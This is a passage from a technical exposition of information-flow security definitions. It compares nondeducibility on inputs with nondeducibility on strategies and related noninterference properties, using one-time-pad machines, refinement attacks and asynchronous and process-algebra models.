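The delay closes the leak because any string $\ell$ that might appear on the low screen can occur with any high strategy. The strategy fixes the first input $y_1$ before the high user has seen any pad bit. If the machine draws $x_1 = \ell_1 \oplus y_1$, the low user sees $\ell_1$. The high user then learns $x_1$, and the strategy fixes $y_2$. If the machine draws $x_2 = \ell_2 \oplus y_2$, the low user sees $\ell_2$, and so on to the end of the string. If the coin is fair, each string of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$ whatever the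 strategy, so the low user can't learn anything about the strategy from the probabilities either.

For instance, an accomplice might try to use the previous round's pad bit in place of the current one, entering $y_i = x_{i-1} \oplus z_i$ (and $z_1$ in the first round). With the secret 1011 and the pad 0110, the accomplice enters 1000 and the low user sees 1110. Each secret bit is still masked by a fresh pad bit that the accomplice could not cancel.

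The pad bits do have to be fresh. Suppose the machine drew a single bit $x$ and used it in every round. The high user could learn $x$ at the end of the first round and send secrets freely from the second. But this machine would already fail nondeducibility on inputs, because the low user could combine the first two outputs,

$$(x \oplus y_1) \oplus (x \oplus y_2) = y_1 \oplus y_2,$$

and learn whether the first two inputs were equal.

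Sutherland's general condition allows any choice of secret, so it might seem that a wider choice would catch the original leak. Suppose we protect the high user's whole view, including the pad bits, rather than only the inputs. In the original machine, a 1 on the low screen now rules out the views in which $x$ and $y$ are equal, so the machine fails, as it should. But the machine that shows $x$ after $y$ fails for the same reason, even though an accomplice cannot use it:

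| When the high user sees $x$ | Only high inputs protected | Whole high view protected | Can an accomplice send $z$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entering $y$ | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| After entering $y$ | Passes | Fails | No |
| Never | Passes | Passes | No |

The machines in the top two rows allow exactly the same combinations of $x$, $y$ and $x \oplus y$. They differ only in whether the high user sees $x$ before or after choosing $y$. A test based only on which of these values can occur together must therefore pass both machines or fail both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A test based on the high user's strategies distinguishes them, because a rule for choosing $y$ can depend on $x$ only if the high user has already seen $x$.

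## Nondeducibility on strategies

Under Sutherland's scheme, the analyst must decide which part of the high side to protect. Protecting only the high inputs is too weak, because the one-time-pad machine can show an accomplice's message on the low screen while every high input sequence remains possible. But protecting everything the high user sees and does is too strict.

### Protecting the whole high view

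A system satisfies *separability* if every possible low view is compatible with every possible high view. In *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, Halpern and Petride (2018) accept that a separable system is secure under any reasonable definition, but they consider separability unrealistic in practice. For example, an audit log on the high side makes some pairs of views impossible.

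Separability also rejects links that nobody can use to send anything. The *shared-random-bit machine* repeats three steps:

1. It draws a random bit $x$.
2. It shows $x$ to both users.
3. It takes a bit $y$ from the high user and discards it.

A low user who sees 0 knows that the high user has also seen 0. In one round there are four possible high views and two possible low views, but only four of the eight pairs can occur, so the machine fails separability. Yet nothing the high user types affects the low screen. Both users see the same random string, but neither chose it, so neither can use it to send the other a message.

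Wittbold and Johnson protected the high user's strategy instead. An accomplice sending a message must behave differently for different messages, and the strategy describes that behaviour completely. It doesn't include the bits that the machine happens to show.

### The definition

Cassez and colleagues define the requirement for their machines with a shared clock. A high strategy $\pi$ is a function that assigns one high action to each possible high view. Take a run of $n$ steps with high actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, and write $u_i$ for the high view after $i$ steps, so that $u_0$ is what the high user sees before acting at all. The run is *consistent* with $\pi$ if

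$$a_{i+1} = \pi(u_i) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } n-1.$$

A run is consistent with a strategy if the high user did what the strategy prescribed at every step. The strategy doesn't determine the low user's actions or the machine's random choices, so many runs can be consistent with it.

Write $V_L(\pi)$ for the set of low views that occur in runs consistent with $\pi$. The machine satisfies *nondeducibility on strategies* if, for all high strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

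$$V_L(\pi_1) = V_L(\pi_2).$$

If one strategy allowed a low view that another did not, a low user with that view could tell that the high user was not following the second strategy.

The definition covers far more behaviours than lists of inputs can describe. In two rounds of the one-time-pad machine, there are only 4 lists of high inputs. But under a strategy, the first input can depend on one pad bit, which allows 4 rules, and the second can depend on two pad bits, which allows 16, so there are 4 × 16 = 64 strategies. In three rounds there are 8 lists and 16,384 strategies.

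The high user follows one strategy for the whole run. In Huang and van der Meyden's logic, each user also picks a strategy at the start and keeps to it. When strategies can use the whole view, this assumption does not prevent an accomplice from changing tactics halfway through, because the strategy can specify when to change and what to do next.

### An equivalent form

Write $V_L$ for the set of all low views that the machine can produce, whatever the high user does. Cassez and colleagues prove that the machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies exactly when

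$$V_L(\pi) = V_L \quad \text{for every high strategy } \pi.$$

One direction is immediate. If every $V_L(\pi)$ equals $V_L$, then they all equal each other.

For the other direction, suppose that all strategies allow the same low views, and take any low view $v$ in $V_L$. Some run $r$ produces $v$. Consider the blind strategy that repeats the high actions of $r$ in order, whatever the high screen shows. The run $r$ is consistent with this strategy, so the strategy allows $v$, and by assumption so does every other strategy. No strategy can allow a low view outside $V_L$, so every strategy allows exactly the views in $V_L$.

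This form matches Wittbold and Johnson's condition, which Alvim reports as requiring that no low view exclude any high strategy. It also makes failures easier to demonstrate, because you only need to find one strategy and one possible low view which that strategy never produces.

#### Strategies that choose at random

An accomplice could also toss a private coin to decide what to enter. We can allow for this by letting a strategy assign a set of permitted actions to each high view, and the high user may pick any of them. Allowing such strategies does not change which systems satisfy the definition.

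Every run under the looser strategy is also a run under some ordinary strategy, one that prescribes the choices the accomplice made in that run. These choices cannot conflict, because the high view grows at every step and so never repeats within a run. If every ordinary strategy allows every low view, the looser strategy does too. For example, on the one-time-pad machine, an accomplice who picks at random between copying the pad bit and entering its opposite can produce either low bit, so the low user can rule out less than before.

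### Why it implies nondeducibility on inputs

Blind strategies also let us prove that nondeducibility on strategies implies nondeducibility. Suppose a machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies. Take any possible low view $v$ of $n$ steps and any sequence $\alpha$ of $n$ high actions. To show that the machine satisfies nondeducibility, we need a run in which the high user performs $\alpha$ and the low user has the view $v$.

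Let $\pi_\alpha$ be the blind strategy that performs $\alpha$ in order and then repeats some arbitrary action forever. By the equivalent form, $\pi_\alpha$ allows $v$, so some run consistent with $\pi_\alpha$ gives the low user that view. This run has $n$ steps, and its high actions are exactly $\alpha$, so the low user cannot exclude $\alpha$. This holds for every $v$ and every $\alpha$ of the right length, so the machine satisfies nondeducibility on inputs.

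The same reasoning shows that nondeducibility on inputs is equivalent to requiring $V_L(\pi) = V_L$ for blind strategies only. A machine that satisfies the old definition but not the new one must therefore fail because of a strategy that reacts to the high screen. Clark and Hunt show in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that strategies need no separate treatment when programs are deterministic, so any such machine must be nondeterministic.

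#### When some inputs are illegal

The proof depends on the machine accepting every action in every state. In McLean's example with identification numbers, the high user may enter any number from $\{1, 2, 3\}$ except the one the low user picked. "Always enter 2" is a blind strategy, but the high user can't follow it when the low user has picked 2.

Suppose we count only strategies that always produce a legal input, such as "enter 1, or 2 if the low user picked 1". The low user can pick any of the three numbers and sees nothing afterwards, whichever of these strategies the high user follows. All these strategies allow the same low views, so the system satisfies nondeducibility on strategies even though it fails nondeducibility on inputs.

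This agrees with McLean's view that the system is intuitively secure, but the result depends on which strategies count. Halpern and O'Neill include every strategy that is consistent with at least one run. "Always enter 2" therefore counts, because the high user can follow it when the low user picks 1 or 3. The low view "picked 2" is incompatible with this strategy, so the system fails nondeducibility on strategies.

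### Applying the definition to the two machines

In one round of either the one-time-pad machine or the shared-random-bit machine, the high user sees a bit and then enters one. The high user has the same four strategies in both, and the table gives the bits that can appear on the low screen under each:

| High strategy | One-time-pad machine | Shared-random-bit machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always enter 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
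| Always enter 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Copy the bit shown | 0 only | 0 or 1 |
| Enter the opposite | 1 only | 0 or 1 |

The one-time-pad machine fails nondeducibility on strategies because copying and entering the opposite allow different low views. The blind strategies, in the first two rows, allow the same low views, so the machine still satisfies nondeducibility on inputs.

Cassez and colleagues use the same pair of strategies for their version with a clock. In their version, a low view that ends in 1 is possible under one strategy and impossible under the other.

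The shared-random-bit machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies for any number of rounds. The machine discards whatever the high user enters, so if it draws the string of bits $\ell$, the low user sees $\ell$ whatever strategy the high user follows. Since the machine can draw any string, every string is possible under every high strategy.

The version of the one-time-pad machine that shows the pad bit only after the high user has typed passes too.

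#### How the three choices compare

Halpern and Petride prove that separability implies nondeducibility on strategies. For any possible low view $v$ and any high strategy $\pi$, separability guarantees a run that combines $v$ with the high view from some run consistent with $\pi$. A high view contains what the high user saw and entered, so it determines whether the high user followed $\pi$. The combined run is therefore also consistent with $\pi$, so $v$ can occur when the high user follows $\pi$.

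For machines that accept every input, separability thus implies nondeducibility on strategies, which implies nondeducibility on inputs. The two example machines show that neither implication can be reversed:

| What the definition protects | One-time-pad machine | Shared-random-bit machine |
|---|---|---|
| High inputs | Passes | Passes |
| High strategy | Fails | Passes |
| Whole high view | Fails | Fails |

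An accomplice can send messages through the one-time-pad machine but not through the shared-random-bit machine, and only the test on strategies separates the two.

### Why the runs alone are not enough

Halpern and Petride use a more flexible version of the definition, in which the analyst specifies the set of strategies that the high user might follow. Any low view that is possible under one strategy in the set must be possible under all of them. A smaller set makes the test easier to pass. In one of their examples, the system passes trivially because the set contains only one strategy, so the low user has no other strategy to distinguish it from.

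Whether the one-time-pad machine passes depends on this set, as a single round shows. Suppose the high user might always enter 0 or always enter 1. Together, these two strategies produce all four runs, and each allows either a 0 or a 1 on the low screen, so the machine passes. Now suppose the high user might copy the pad bit or enter its opposite. These strategies also produce all four runs, but the first allows only a 0 on the low screen and the second only a 1, so the machine fails.

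The set of possible runs is the same in both cases. An analyst who had a complete list of runs but did not know which strategies produced them could not tell whether the machine was secure. Halpern and Petride exclude such cases by assuming that each strategy can produce at least one run that no combination of the others can. Cassez and colleagues avoid the problem by always including every strategy.

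Halpern and Petride find that, even with their assumption, McLean's later framework for comparing security properties cannot express nondeducibility on strategies. In that framework, one takes two runs of a system and checks whether some run combines specified parts of each, such as the low view of one and the high inputs of the other. The framework's 81 types of combination do cover both separability and the requirement that any low view fit any high inputs.

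### The strategy as Sutherland's secret

McLean's framework combines parts of runs, but Sutherland's worlds can contain more than a run. Let each world be a pair $(\pi, r)$, where $\pi$ is a high strategy and $r$ is a run consistent with it. The protected value and the observation are then

$$g(\pi, r) = \pi, \qquad h(\pi, r) = \text{the low view in } r.$$

Applied to strategies, Sutherland's condition requires that for every strategy $\pi$ and every possible low view $v$, some run consistent with $\pi$ gives the low user the view $v$. This is the equivalent form of nondeducibility on strategies. Unlike input sequences, strategies need no adjustment for length, because one strategy covers runs of every length.

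One round of the one-time-pad machine has four runs but eight worlds, because each run is consistent with two strategies. A grid of four strategies by two low bits also has eight cells, but two stay empty because both worlds in which the high user copies fall in the column for 0, and both in which the high user enters the opposite fall in the column for 1. In the shared-random-bit machine, the eight worlds fill all eight cells.

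The 1990 counterexample therefore refutes the choice of high inputs as $g$, but not the general scheme. *On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case* (2016) likewise treats nondeducibility on inputs as one instance of the scheme. Halpern and O'Neill attribute the failure to models that describe the high user only by inputs and outputs. They add the strategy to the high user's state, which makes nondeducibility on strategies a special case of secrecy defined by knowledge.

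Huang and van der Meyden also make each user's strategy part of the state of the system. In their logic, nondeducibility on strategies requires that at every moment of every run, and for every high strategy $\pi$, the low user does not know that the high user isn't following $\pi$. The formula has the same form as theirs for ordinary nondeducibility, with the high user's strategy in place of the high user's current observation. They point out that most earlier logics of knowledge and strategy could not express this requirement, because a run in those logics does not record which strategies produced it.

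This defence of Sutherland has a drawback. If an analyst can add anything to a world, the scheme can accommodate almost any counterexample, but on its own it then does little to show whether a system is safe. Most of the difficulty is in choosing $g$, which is what Wittbold and Johnson contributed.

#### Secrets that the system creates

Protecting strategies also protects any secret the high side has before the run begins. Suppose an accomplice plans to follow a strategy $\pi_z$ that depends on a secret $z$. If every $\pi_z$ allows every low view, then a low user cannot rule out any value of $z$ from any view, even if the user knows which strategy goes with each value.

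Nondeducibility on strategies may not protect a secret that the system itself creates. Suppose the bits in the shared-random-bit machine are an encryption key meant only for the high user. Showing them to the low user is then a serious leak. The machine still satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, because the leak doesn't depend on anything the high user does, but it violates separability.

If we follow McLean and count the program that generates the key as a source of high inputs, its possible strategies include "always produce 0" and "always produce 1", which lead to different low views. The machine therefore fails, as it should if the key is secret. If the bits are only a public random number, there is no reason to count their source as a high user, and the machine passes.

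### How often each low view occurs

Nondeducibility on strategies depends only on which low views can occur under each strategy, not on how often they occur. A strategy that makes a view almost certain and one that makes it extremely rare both count as allowing it.

Halpern and O'Neill give an example of how much this can hide. A high user types a word from a list of $n$ words, each equally likely, and the system sends it to the low screen. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, a cosmic ray strikes during transmission and the screen shows a random word from the list instead. The high user receives no information about what the low user sees.

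They use the example to criticize definitions based only on possibility, and it applies here as well. Whatever strategy the high user follows, a cosmic ray could put any word on the screen, so the system satisfies nondeducibility on strategies. But the probability that the word on the screen is the one the high user typed is

$$1 - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

With 1,000 words and a 1 per cent chance of a cosmic ray, looking at the screen raises the low user's chance of guessing the word from 1 in 1,000 to about 99 per cent. An accomplice could use the system to send a long message with about one wrong word in a hundred.

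Gray and Syverson's *probabilistic noninterference*, which Halpern and O'Neill restate in their own framework, closes this gap. It assumes that the high user, the low user and the system make their random choices independently at each step. For any fixed low strategy, every low view $v$ must then have the same probability under all high strategies:

$$P_{\pi_1}(v) = P_{\pi_2}(v).$$

The cosmic-ray system fails this test. A given word appears on the low screen with probability of about 0.99 if the high user types it, but only 0.00001 if the high user types any other word. The shared-random-bit machine passes even if its coin is biased, because the high user's strategy does not affect how the coin lands.

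## When strategies make a difference

Checking a system against every high strategy takes much more work than checking it against every list of high inputs. For some kinds of system the extra work is unnecessary, because any such system that protects the high inputs also protects the high strategy. This depends on whether the system makes unpredictable choices of its own, and on whether the low view can show that the high user must already have acted.

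### Programs that interact with their users

O'Neill and colleagues work with programs in a small language that has assignments, conditionals, loops, and commands to read a number from a channel or write one to it. The low user has channel L, and the high user has channel H. When a program reaches an input command, it waits for the user on that channel to enter a number, which in this model the user eventually does. Users see only what passes along their own channel. They have no clock, so they cannot tell how long the program has been waiting for someone else.

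Each channel has its own strategy, which determines the next number to enter from everything that has passed along that channel so far. Write $V_L(\lambda, \pi)$ for the set of low views that the program can produce when the low user follows $\lambda$ and the high user follows $\pi$, including the views from unfinished runs. The program satisfies the condition if, for every low strategy $\lambda$, all high strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and all starting values of the program's variables,

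$$V_L(\lambda, \pi_1) = V_L(\lambda, \pi_2).$$

This is nondeducibility on strategies with the low user's strategy held fixed. If only the high user changes strategy, the low user's possible views must stay the same.

The condition protects only what the high user does through channel H. A program that writes the variable $x$ to L satisfies the condition if it never reads from H, even if $x$ held a secret at the start. An analyst who wants to protect that starting value can begin the program with a command that reads $x$ from H, and the program will then fail the condition.

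A program can also leak without sending the low user any data that depends on the secret:

```
input x from H
if x = 0 then loop forever
output 1 to L
```

If the high user enters 0, the program never reaches its last line and the low screen stays blank. If the high user enters any other number, a 1 appears on the low screen. The program never writes any value other than 1 to L, but a low user who sees the 1 can rule out the strategy "always enter 0", so the program fails the condition.

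The low user learns something only when the 1 arrives. A blank screen could mean that the program is stuck in its loop or that the high user has not answered yet. Every high strategy allows a blank screen for a while, so a low user who is still waiting cannot rule out any of them.

Clark and Hunt describe a program in which this assumption about waiting hides a possible leak. The program reads $x$ from H, then unpredictably chooses to test either $x$ or the constant 1. If the tested value is 0, it loops forever. Otherwise it writes 0 to L. Whatever the high user enters, the low screen may be blank so far or may show 0, so the program passes. But the screen can stay blank forever only if $x$ is 0, so the program is secure only if the low user can never conclude that it has hung.

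### Choices that someone settles later

Programs are often nondeterministic because their designers have left a choice open. A specification may allow either of two actions, and a compiler, a scheduler or another programmer later picks one. Narrowing the options in this way is called *refinement*. In a *refinement attack*, a program that looks secure while the choice is open leaks information once the choice is made.

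In O'Neill and colleagues' example, a program reads $x$ from H and then writes either 0 or 1 to L. If a coin toss decides which, the low user learns nothing about $x$. But an implementer could make the program write 0 when $x$ is even and 1 when $x$ is odd. The specification allows both versions, and it satisfies nondeducibility on strategies because either output can follow any high strategy.

An implementer can also cause a leak without using the secret. Suppose a program reads a bit $y$ from H, sets $x$ to 0 or 1, and writes $x \oplus y$ to L. The program satisfies nondeducibility as long as $x$ can take either value. But if the implementer always sets $x$ to 0, the program writes $y$ to L.

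To guard against such attacks, O'Neill and colleagues test the program separately for each way of settling its choices. They label every choice L or H and give each label an infinite list of bits, fixed before the program starts. When the program reaches a choice, the next bit from the list with that label selects one of the two options. They call the pair of lists a *refiner*. A program satisfies *noninterference under refinement* if, for every refiner, changing the high strategy leaves the possible low views unchanged. The program that writes $x \oplus y$ fails, because a refiner whose first bit is 0 makes it write $y$.

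The two labels need separate lists because the number of choices can itself depend on a secret. Consider a program that does the following:

1. It reads $x$ from H.
2. If $x$ is 0, it makes a high choice between two options that both do nothing.
3. It makes a low choice between writing 0 and writing 1 to L.

Suppose all choices shared the list 1, 0, ... If $x$ is 0, the pointless choice in step 2 uses up the 1, and the program takes the 0 in step 3 and writes 0. If $x$ is 1, the program skips step 2, takes the 1 and writes 1, so the low user can read $x$ from the screen. With separate lists, step 3 uses the first bit of the low list whatever $x$ is. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that a real implementation could draw its high and low choices from separate streams of pseudorandom numbers.

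#### Limits of the condition

A refiner fixes its bits before the run starts, so it cannot represent an implementer who looks at $x$ before choosing. The first example therefore passes noninterference under refinement, even though writing 0 when $x$ is even and 1 when it is odd would leak its parity. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers choices a compiler could make in advance but not choices that depend on the values of variables during the run. The condition rules out only harmful fixed choices, so whoever builds the system must still ensure that no choice depends on a secret.

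A stricter alternative, *observational determinism*, requires that the low user always see the same outputs for the same low inputs. It rejects the first example because the low screen can show either 0 or 1. O'Neill and colleagues note that observational determinism implies their own condition, and they conjecture that the two are equivalent where the system's choices may depend on secrets.

Clark and Hunt object that noninterference under refinement can't distinguish the one-time-pad machine from its safe variant, in which the high user sees the pad bit only after typing. If a refiner makes every pad bit 0, both machines copy the high user's input to the low screen, so both fail. Clark and Hunt instead separate two uses of nondeterminism. A designer may leave a choice open because it doesn't matter, or may deliberately add noise to hide a secret. Testing every way of settling the choice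 makes sense in the first case, but in the second it removes the noise that the system depends on.

O'Neill and colleagues can describe noise, since their language has a separate command for choices with known probabilities. If the designer uses this command for the pad and makes each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, the safe variant satisfies probabilistic noninterference and the leaky one does not. This answers the objection when the designer knows the probabilities. A designer who knows only that the noise is unpredictable still has no version of the refinement test that separates the two machines.

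### An honest user who copies a code

The one-time-pad machine leaks through an accomplice, but strategies can matter even when everyone on the high side is loyal. Clark and Hunt give an example, which they credit to David Sands. Alice is shopping on a website that promises never to reveal her credit card number to Bob. For simplicity, suppose that the number is a single bit $x$.

After Alice enters $x$, the site picks a hidden bit $k$ and shows her $k \oplus x$, which it calls a discount code. Later it asks her for the code. Alice enters some bit $y$, and the site sends $k \oplus y$ to Bob. If she enters the code she was given, then $y = k \oplus x$, and Bob receives her card number:

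| Card number $x$ | Hidden bit $k$ | Code that Alice sees and enters | Bob sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The site still satisfies nondeducibility on inputs. Alice can enter four combinations of $x$ and $y$, and Bob can see 0 or 1 after any of them. If he sees 0, $k$ was equal to $y$, and if he sees 1, it was not, but he knows neither $k$ nor $y$. The site's owner could therefore prove that what Bob sees never rules out any input Alice might have typed.

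Alice is loyal and does not know that the code contains her card number. She leaks it by copying something from her screen, as the site expects. Cassez and colleagues require a high user to be both trusted and equally likely to behave in any possible way before relying on nondeducibility on inputs, and Alice meets only the first condition. A system with a trusted high user may therefore still need the stronger definition if it can prompt that user to react to what it shows.

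### Deterministic programs

The website and the one-time-pad machine both make a hidden random choice, then show the high user something that depends on it while the user can still react. Clark and Hunt prove that if an interactive program is deterministic and fixed lists of high inputs make no difference to the low user, then no high strategy can make a difference either.

They call a fixed list of inputs a *stream*. Whenever the program reads an input, the user enters the next item on the list, so following a stream is a blind strategy. They call a program deterministic if nothing can vary at any step except the value a user enters. Their high users can watch the low channel as well as their own and choose inputs at random, so the result covers more strategies than O'Neill and colleagues allow.

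A deterministic version of the one-time-pad machine shows why watching the screen doesn't help. Suppose that the pad bits always alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and that an accomplice wants to send 1011. The accomplice can work out the inputs before the run begins:

$$1011 \oplus 0101 = 1110.$$

If the high user types 1110 without looking at the machine's output, the low screen shows 1011. Any other input list would have produced a different output, so a low user who reads 1011 knows that the high user typed 1110. The machine therefore fails nondeducibility on inputs, and finding the leak doesn't require considering strategies.

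#### The proof

The proof extends this to every deterministic program, including those that also take inputs from the low user. Clark and Hunt first show that random strategies add nothing, so we can assume each strategy prescribes a single input for each view. Suppose the low user follows $\lambda$, and some low view $v$ can occur when the high user follows $\pi_1$ but not when they follow $\pi_2$. We need two high streams that the low user can tell apart in the same way.

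1. Run the program with $\lambda$ and $\pi_1$. Nothing is left to chance, so events can unfold in only one way. Write down everything the low user enters as a stream $\ell$ and everything the high user enters as a stream $a$.
2. Run the program with $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$, and write down everything the high user enters as a stream $b$.
3. Run the program with the streams $\ell$ and $a$. Every input is the same as in step 1, so the run is the same and $v$ occurs.
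4. Run the program with the streams $\ell$ and $b$. This time $v$ cannot occur.

The last step needs an argument because the low user in step 2 may have reacted to the screen and entered something different from $\ell$. Suppose $v$ did occur in step 4. Up to that point, the low user would have seen exactly what they saw in step 1. The strategy $\lambda$ depends only on the low view, so it would have prescribed the same low inputs as $\ell$. The run in step 4 would then match the run in step 2 until $v$ occurred, so $v$ could occur with $\pi_2$, which contradicts the starting assumption.

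The streams $a$ and $b$ therefore lead to different low views when the low user enters $\ell$. An accomplice with a fixed list can produce any leak that an accomplice who reacts can produce.

The first two steps require determinism. When the program makes random choices, a single strategy can lead to many different input lists. On the original one-time-pad machine, an accomplice who sends 1011 must enter a different list for each pad, so no single list can replace that strategy.

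The low stream $\ell$ can matter even when the low user never reacts to anything. Clark and Hunt give a deterministic program that reads a number from H and, if it is 0, reads one number from L and ignores it. The program then reads the next number from L and writes it back to L. If the low user's stream starts with 0 and then 1, the screen shows 1 when the high input is 0, and 0 otherwise. The high number determines which of the low user's inputs comes back, even though the program never copies the high number anywhere.

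#### What this means for refinement

Once a refiner has settled every choice, a program is deterministic, so by Clark and Hunt's theorem we can test noninterference under refinement with streams alone. Such a test cannot distinguish the one-time-pad machine from its safe variant, which explains Clark and Hunt's complaint about the two machines. The machines differ only in whether the high user sees the pad bit before typing, and a user who follows a stream ignores the pad bit either way.

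### Systems without a clock

Even some nondeterministic systems need no separate treatment of strategies. *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2008) proves this for a class of *asynchronous* machines, in which the users share no clock. The users act one at a time, in any order and as often as they like, and the machine accepts every action in every state. In the simpler of the paper's two models, users receive an observation only when they act themselves. The low view is then the list of low actions and their results, which does not show how much time has passed or how often the high user has acted.

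In this setting, a high strategy gives either an action or "do nothing" for each high view. A run is consistent with the strategy if every action the high user takes is the one the strategy prescribes. This rule doesn't determine when the high user gets to act. If the strategy prescribes "enter 1", the low user may still act a hundred times before the high user enters the 1.

For these machines, nondeducibility on inputs requires that every low view be compatible with every sequence of high actions, of any length. Van der Meyden and Zhang show that this is equivalent to the much simpler property that every possible low view can occur in a run where the high user does nothing.

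One direction is immediate, because the empty sequence is among those the low user must not be able to rule out. For the other direction, suppose that a low view $v$ can occur while the high user does nothing, and take any sequence $\alpha$ of high actions. If the low user reaches $v$ first and the high user then performs $\alpha$, the low view is still $v$, because the low user does not act again. So $v$ is compatible with $\alpha$.

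The same property is also equivalent to nondeducibility on strategies. If $v$ can occur while the high user does nothing, then every high strategy allows $v$, because the run that produces it contains no high action that could violate the strategy. Conversely, "always do nothing" is a strategy, so if every strategy allows $v$, then $v$ can occur without any high actions. For these machines, protecting inputs is therefore equivalent to protecting strategies.

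The argument fails for the shared-clock machines that Cassez and colleagues use, because both users act at every tick, so the high user can't fall behind. Adding a "wait" action would not change this, because a strategy that prescribes "enter 1" at the third tick would still rule out every run in which the high user waits then.

### Testing a process against every partner

The definition also has a version in *process algebra*, which describes systems as processes that communicate when one sends an output that another accepts as an input. Focardi and Gorrieri's *Classification of Security Properties* uses process algebra to compare many definitions of security in one framework. The high user becomes another process, and connecting it to the system takes the place of choosing a strategy.

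A process $P$ satisfies *nondeducibility on compositions* if connecting it to any high process $Q$ leaves the possible low views unchanged. Write $P \parallel Q$ for the two processes connected through their high inputs and outputs, and $V_L(P)$ for the low views of $P$ on its own, when all its high events can occur freely. The requirement is that

$$V_L(P \parallel Q) = V_L(P) \quad \text{for every high process } Q.$$

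*A Uniform Approach for the Definition of Security Properties* (1999) extends this check against all possible hostile processes to other security properties, such as authentication, where the hostile process is an intruder trying to impersonate someone.

A partner process can refuse an output, which a strategy cannot do. Suppose that $P$ must deliver a message to its high partner before it shows anything to the low user, and that it accepts but ignores everything the partner sends. No high input affects the low screen. But a partner that refuses the message keeps the low screen blank forever, so $P$ fails nondeducibility on compositions. Whether this is a real leak depends on the system. A partner can hold up a program that waits for confirmation of delivery, but a user looking at a screen cannot stop the next line from appearing.

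For systems of the second kind, Focardi and Gorrieri also consider a version that allows only partners that accept every output. Van der Meyden and Zhang report their finding that, if the system itself also accepts every input at any time, this version is equivalent to nondeducibility on inputs. (They add that for such systems it makes no difference whether partners may refuse, but the process that waits to deliver a message seems to be an exception.)

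The reason is much the same as for asynchronous machines. If a partner that accepts everything and never sends anything leaves all the low views possible, then every low view can occur without any high input. Any other partner that accepts everything might be slow to send its first input, so it also leaves every low view possible. So testing the silent partner is enough, even though infinitely many partners accept everything.

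Without the requirement to accept every input, neither nondeducibility on inputs nor nondeducibility on compositions implies the other, as Focardi (1995) points out in *A Classification of Security Properties for Process Algebras*. A process that accepts one high input, ignores it and then accepts no more has no effect on the low user, so it satisfies nondeducibility on compositions. But it fails nondeducibility on inputs as defined for these systems, because a sequence of two high inputs never occurs.

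### Why the one-time-pad program still leaks

These results suggest that protecting inputs is enough in asynchronous systems, but the one-time-pad program that O'Neill and colleagues describe seems to be a counterexample. Its users have no clock, and an observer cannot rule out any list of high inputs, yet an accomplice still sends secrets in plain text.

The reason is the program's input command. After showing the high user a pad bit, the program waits for a reply and writes nothing to the low channel until the reply arrives. A low user who has seen three bits therefore knows that the high user has entered at least three replies. Van der Meyden and Zhang's argument relies on low views that can occur while the high user does nothing, and for this program the only such view is one in which the low user has seen no bits.

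The program doesn't contradict Clark and Hunt's theorem, because it fails their version of nondeducibility on inputs. That version requires the low view to be compatible with every sequence of high inputs, including the empty one, and a single bit on the low screen rules out the empty sequence. The program passes only under a definition that lets the low user know how many inputs the high user has entered. Clark and Hunt's streams allow this because each stream is endless, and the low user does not learn which items are on it.

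Their stricter version doesn't solve the problem either, since it also rejects the safe variant, which waits for the high user in every round too. Of the four tests in this table, only the one on strategies gives the right answer for both programs:

| What must stay the same or remain possible | Pad bit shown before input | Pad bit shown after input |
|---|---|---|
| Every high stream, for each low view | Passes | Passes |
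| Every finite high input sequence, for each low view | Fails | Fails |
| Low views under all high strategies, for each refiner | Fails | Fails |
| Low views under all high strategies | Fails | Passes |

An accomplice on the one-time-pad machine has to cancel each pad bit before the low user sees the result. A shared clock makes this possible by forcing the high user to act at a known moment. An input command that waits for input has the same effect without a clock.

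Strategies can also make a difference when users simply take turns. *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2013) studies machines on which a scheduler decides who acts next. In one example, the low and high users alternate, starting with the low user, whose first action takes the machine to one of two states that only the high user can tell apart. The leak then works as in Cassez and colleagues' version of the one-time-pad machine, and nondeducibility on inputs again fails to detect it.

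#### When the high user may miss a turn

A system without a clock is not necessarily safer. Suppose a low user presses a button to ask for the next bit. If the high user has entered a bit since the last press, the machine shows that bit, and otherwise it shows a random one. The machine accepts all actions at all times, and every string of bits can appear on the low screen while the high user does nothing. So it satisfies nondeducibility on inputs and, by van der Meyden and Zhang's theorem, nondeducibility on strategies. But a high user who is colluding with the low user, and always enters a bit before the next press, can send a whole document without error.

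The low user can never be certain that any of the text is genuine, since the accomplice might have been too slow and the machine might have produced the same text at random. Under a definition based on possibility, this remote chance is enough for the machine to pass. The two definitions agree in asynchronous models partly because both always allow for an accomplice who never acts. In their 2013 paper, van der Meyden and Zhang accept that asynchronous models suit some distributed systems, but observe that they give the attacker relatively little power and leave out attacks that depend on timing.

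Van der Meyden and Zhang's scheduled machines have the same weakness if the scheduler may skip the high user's turn. In one case, every low view is consistent with every high strategy, because all the low views can arise when the high user gets no turn at the start. But a low user who found out that the high user had gone first could sometimes work out what the high user did. Van der Meyden and Zhang therefore define a stronger version of nondeducibility on strategies. For every run and every high strategy, there must be a run that is consistent with the strategy, gives the low user the same view, and has the users acting in the same order.

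The machine with the button fails this version. If the high user acts before the first press and the low user sees 1, no run with the same order of turns is consistent with "always enter 0". The two versions agree whenever the low user can already work out the order of turns, as when the system follows a fixed timetable. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on whether the low user might learn the order in some other way, for instance because the low user and the accomplice both have watches.

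## Connecting systems and checking them

Engineers who build large systems out of smaller ones would save a lot of work if they could check each part for leaks and then trust the whole, but nondeducibility on inputs doesn't allow this. Cassez and colleagues credit Daryl McCullough with showing, in a 1988 paper, that two systems can each satisfy the definition while the system formed by connecting them violates it.

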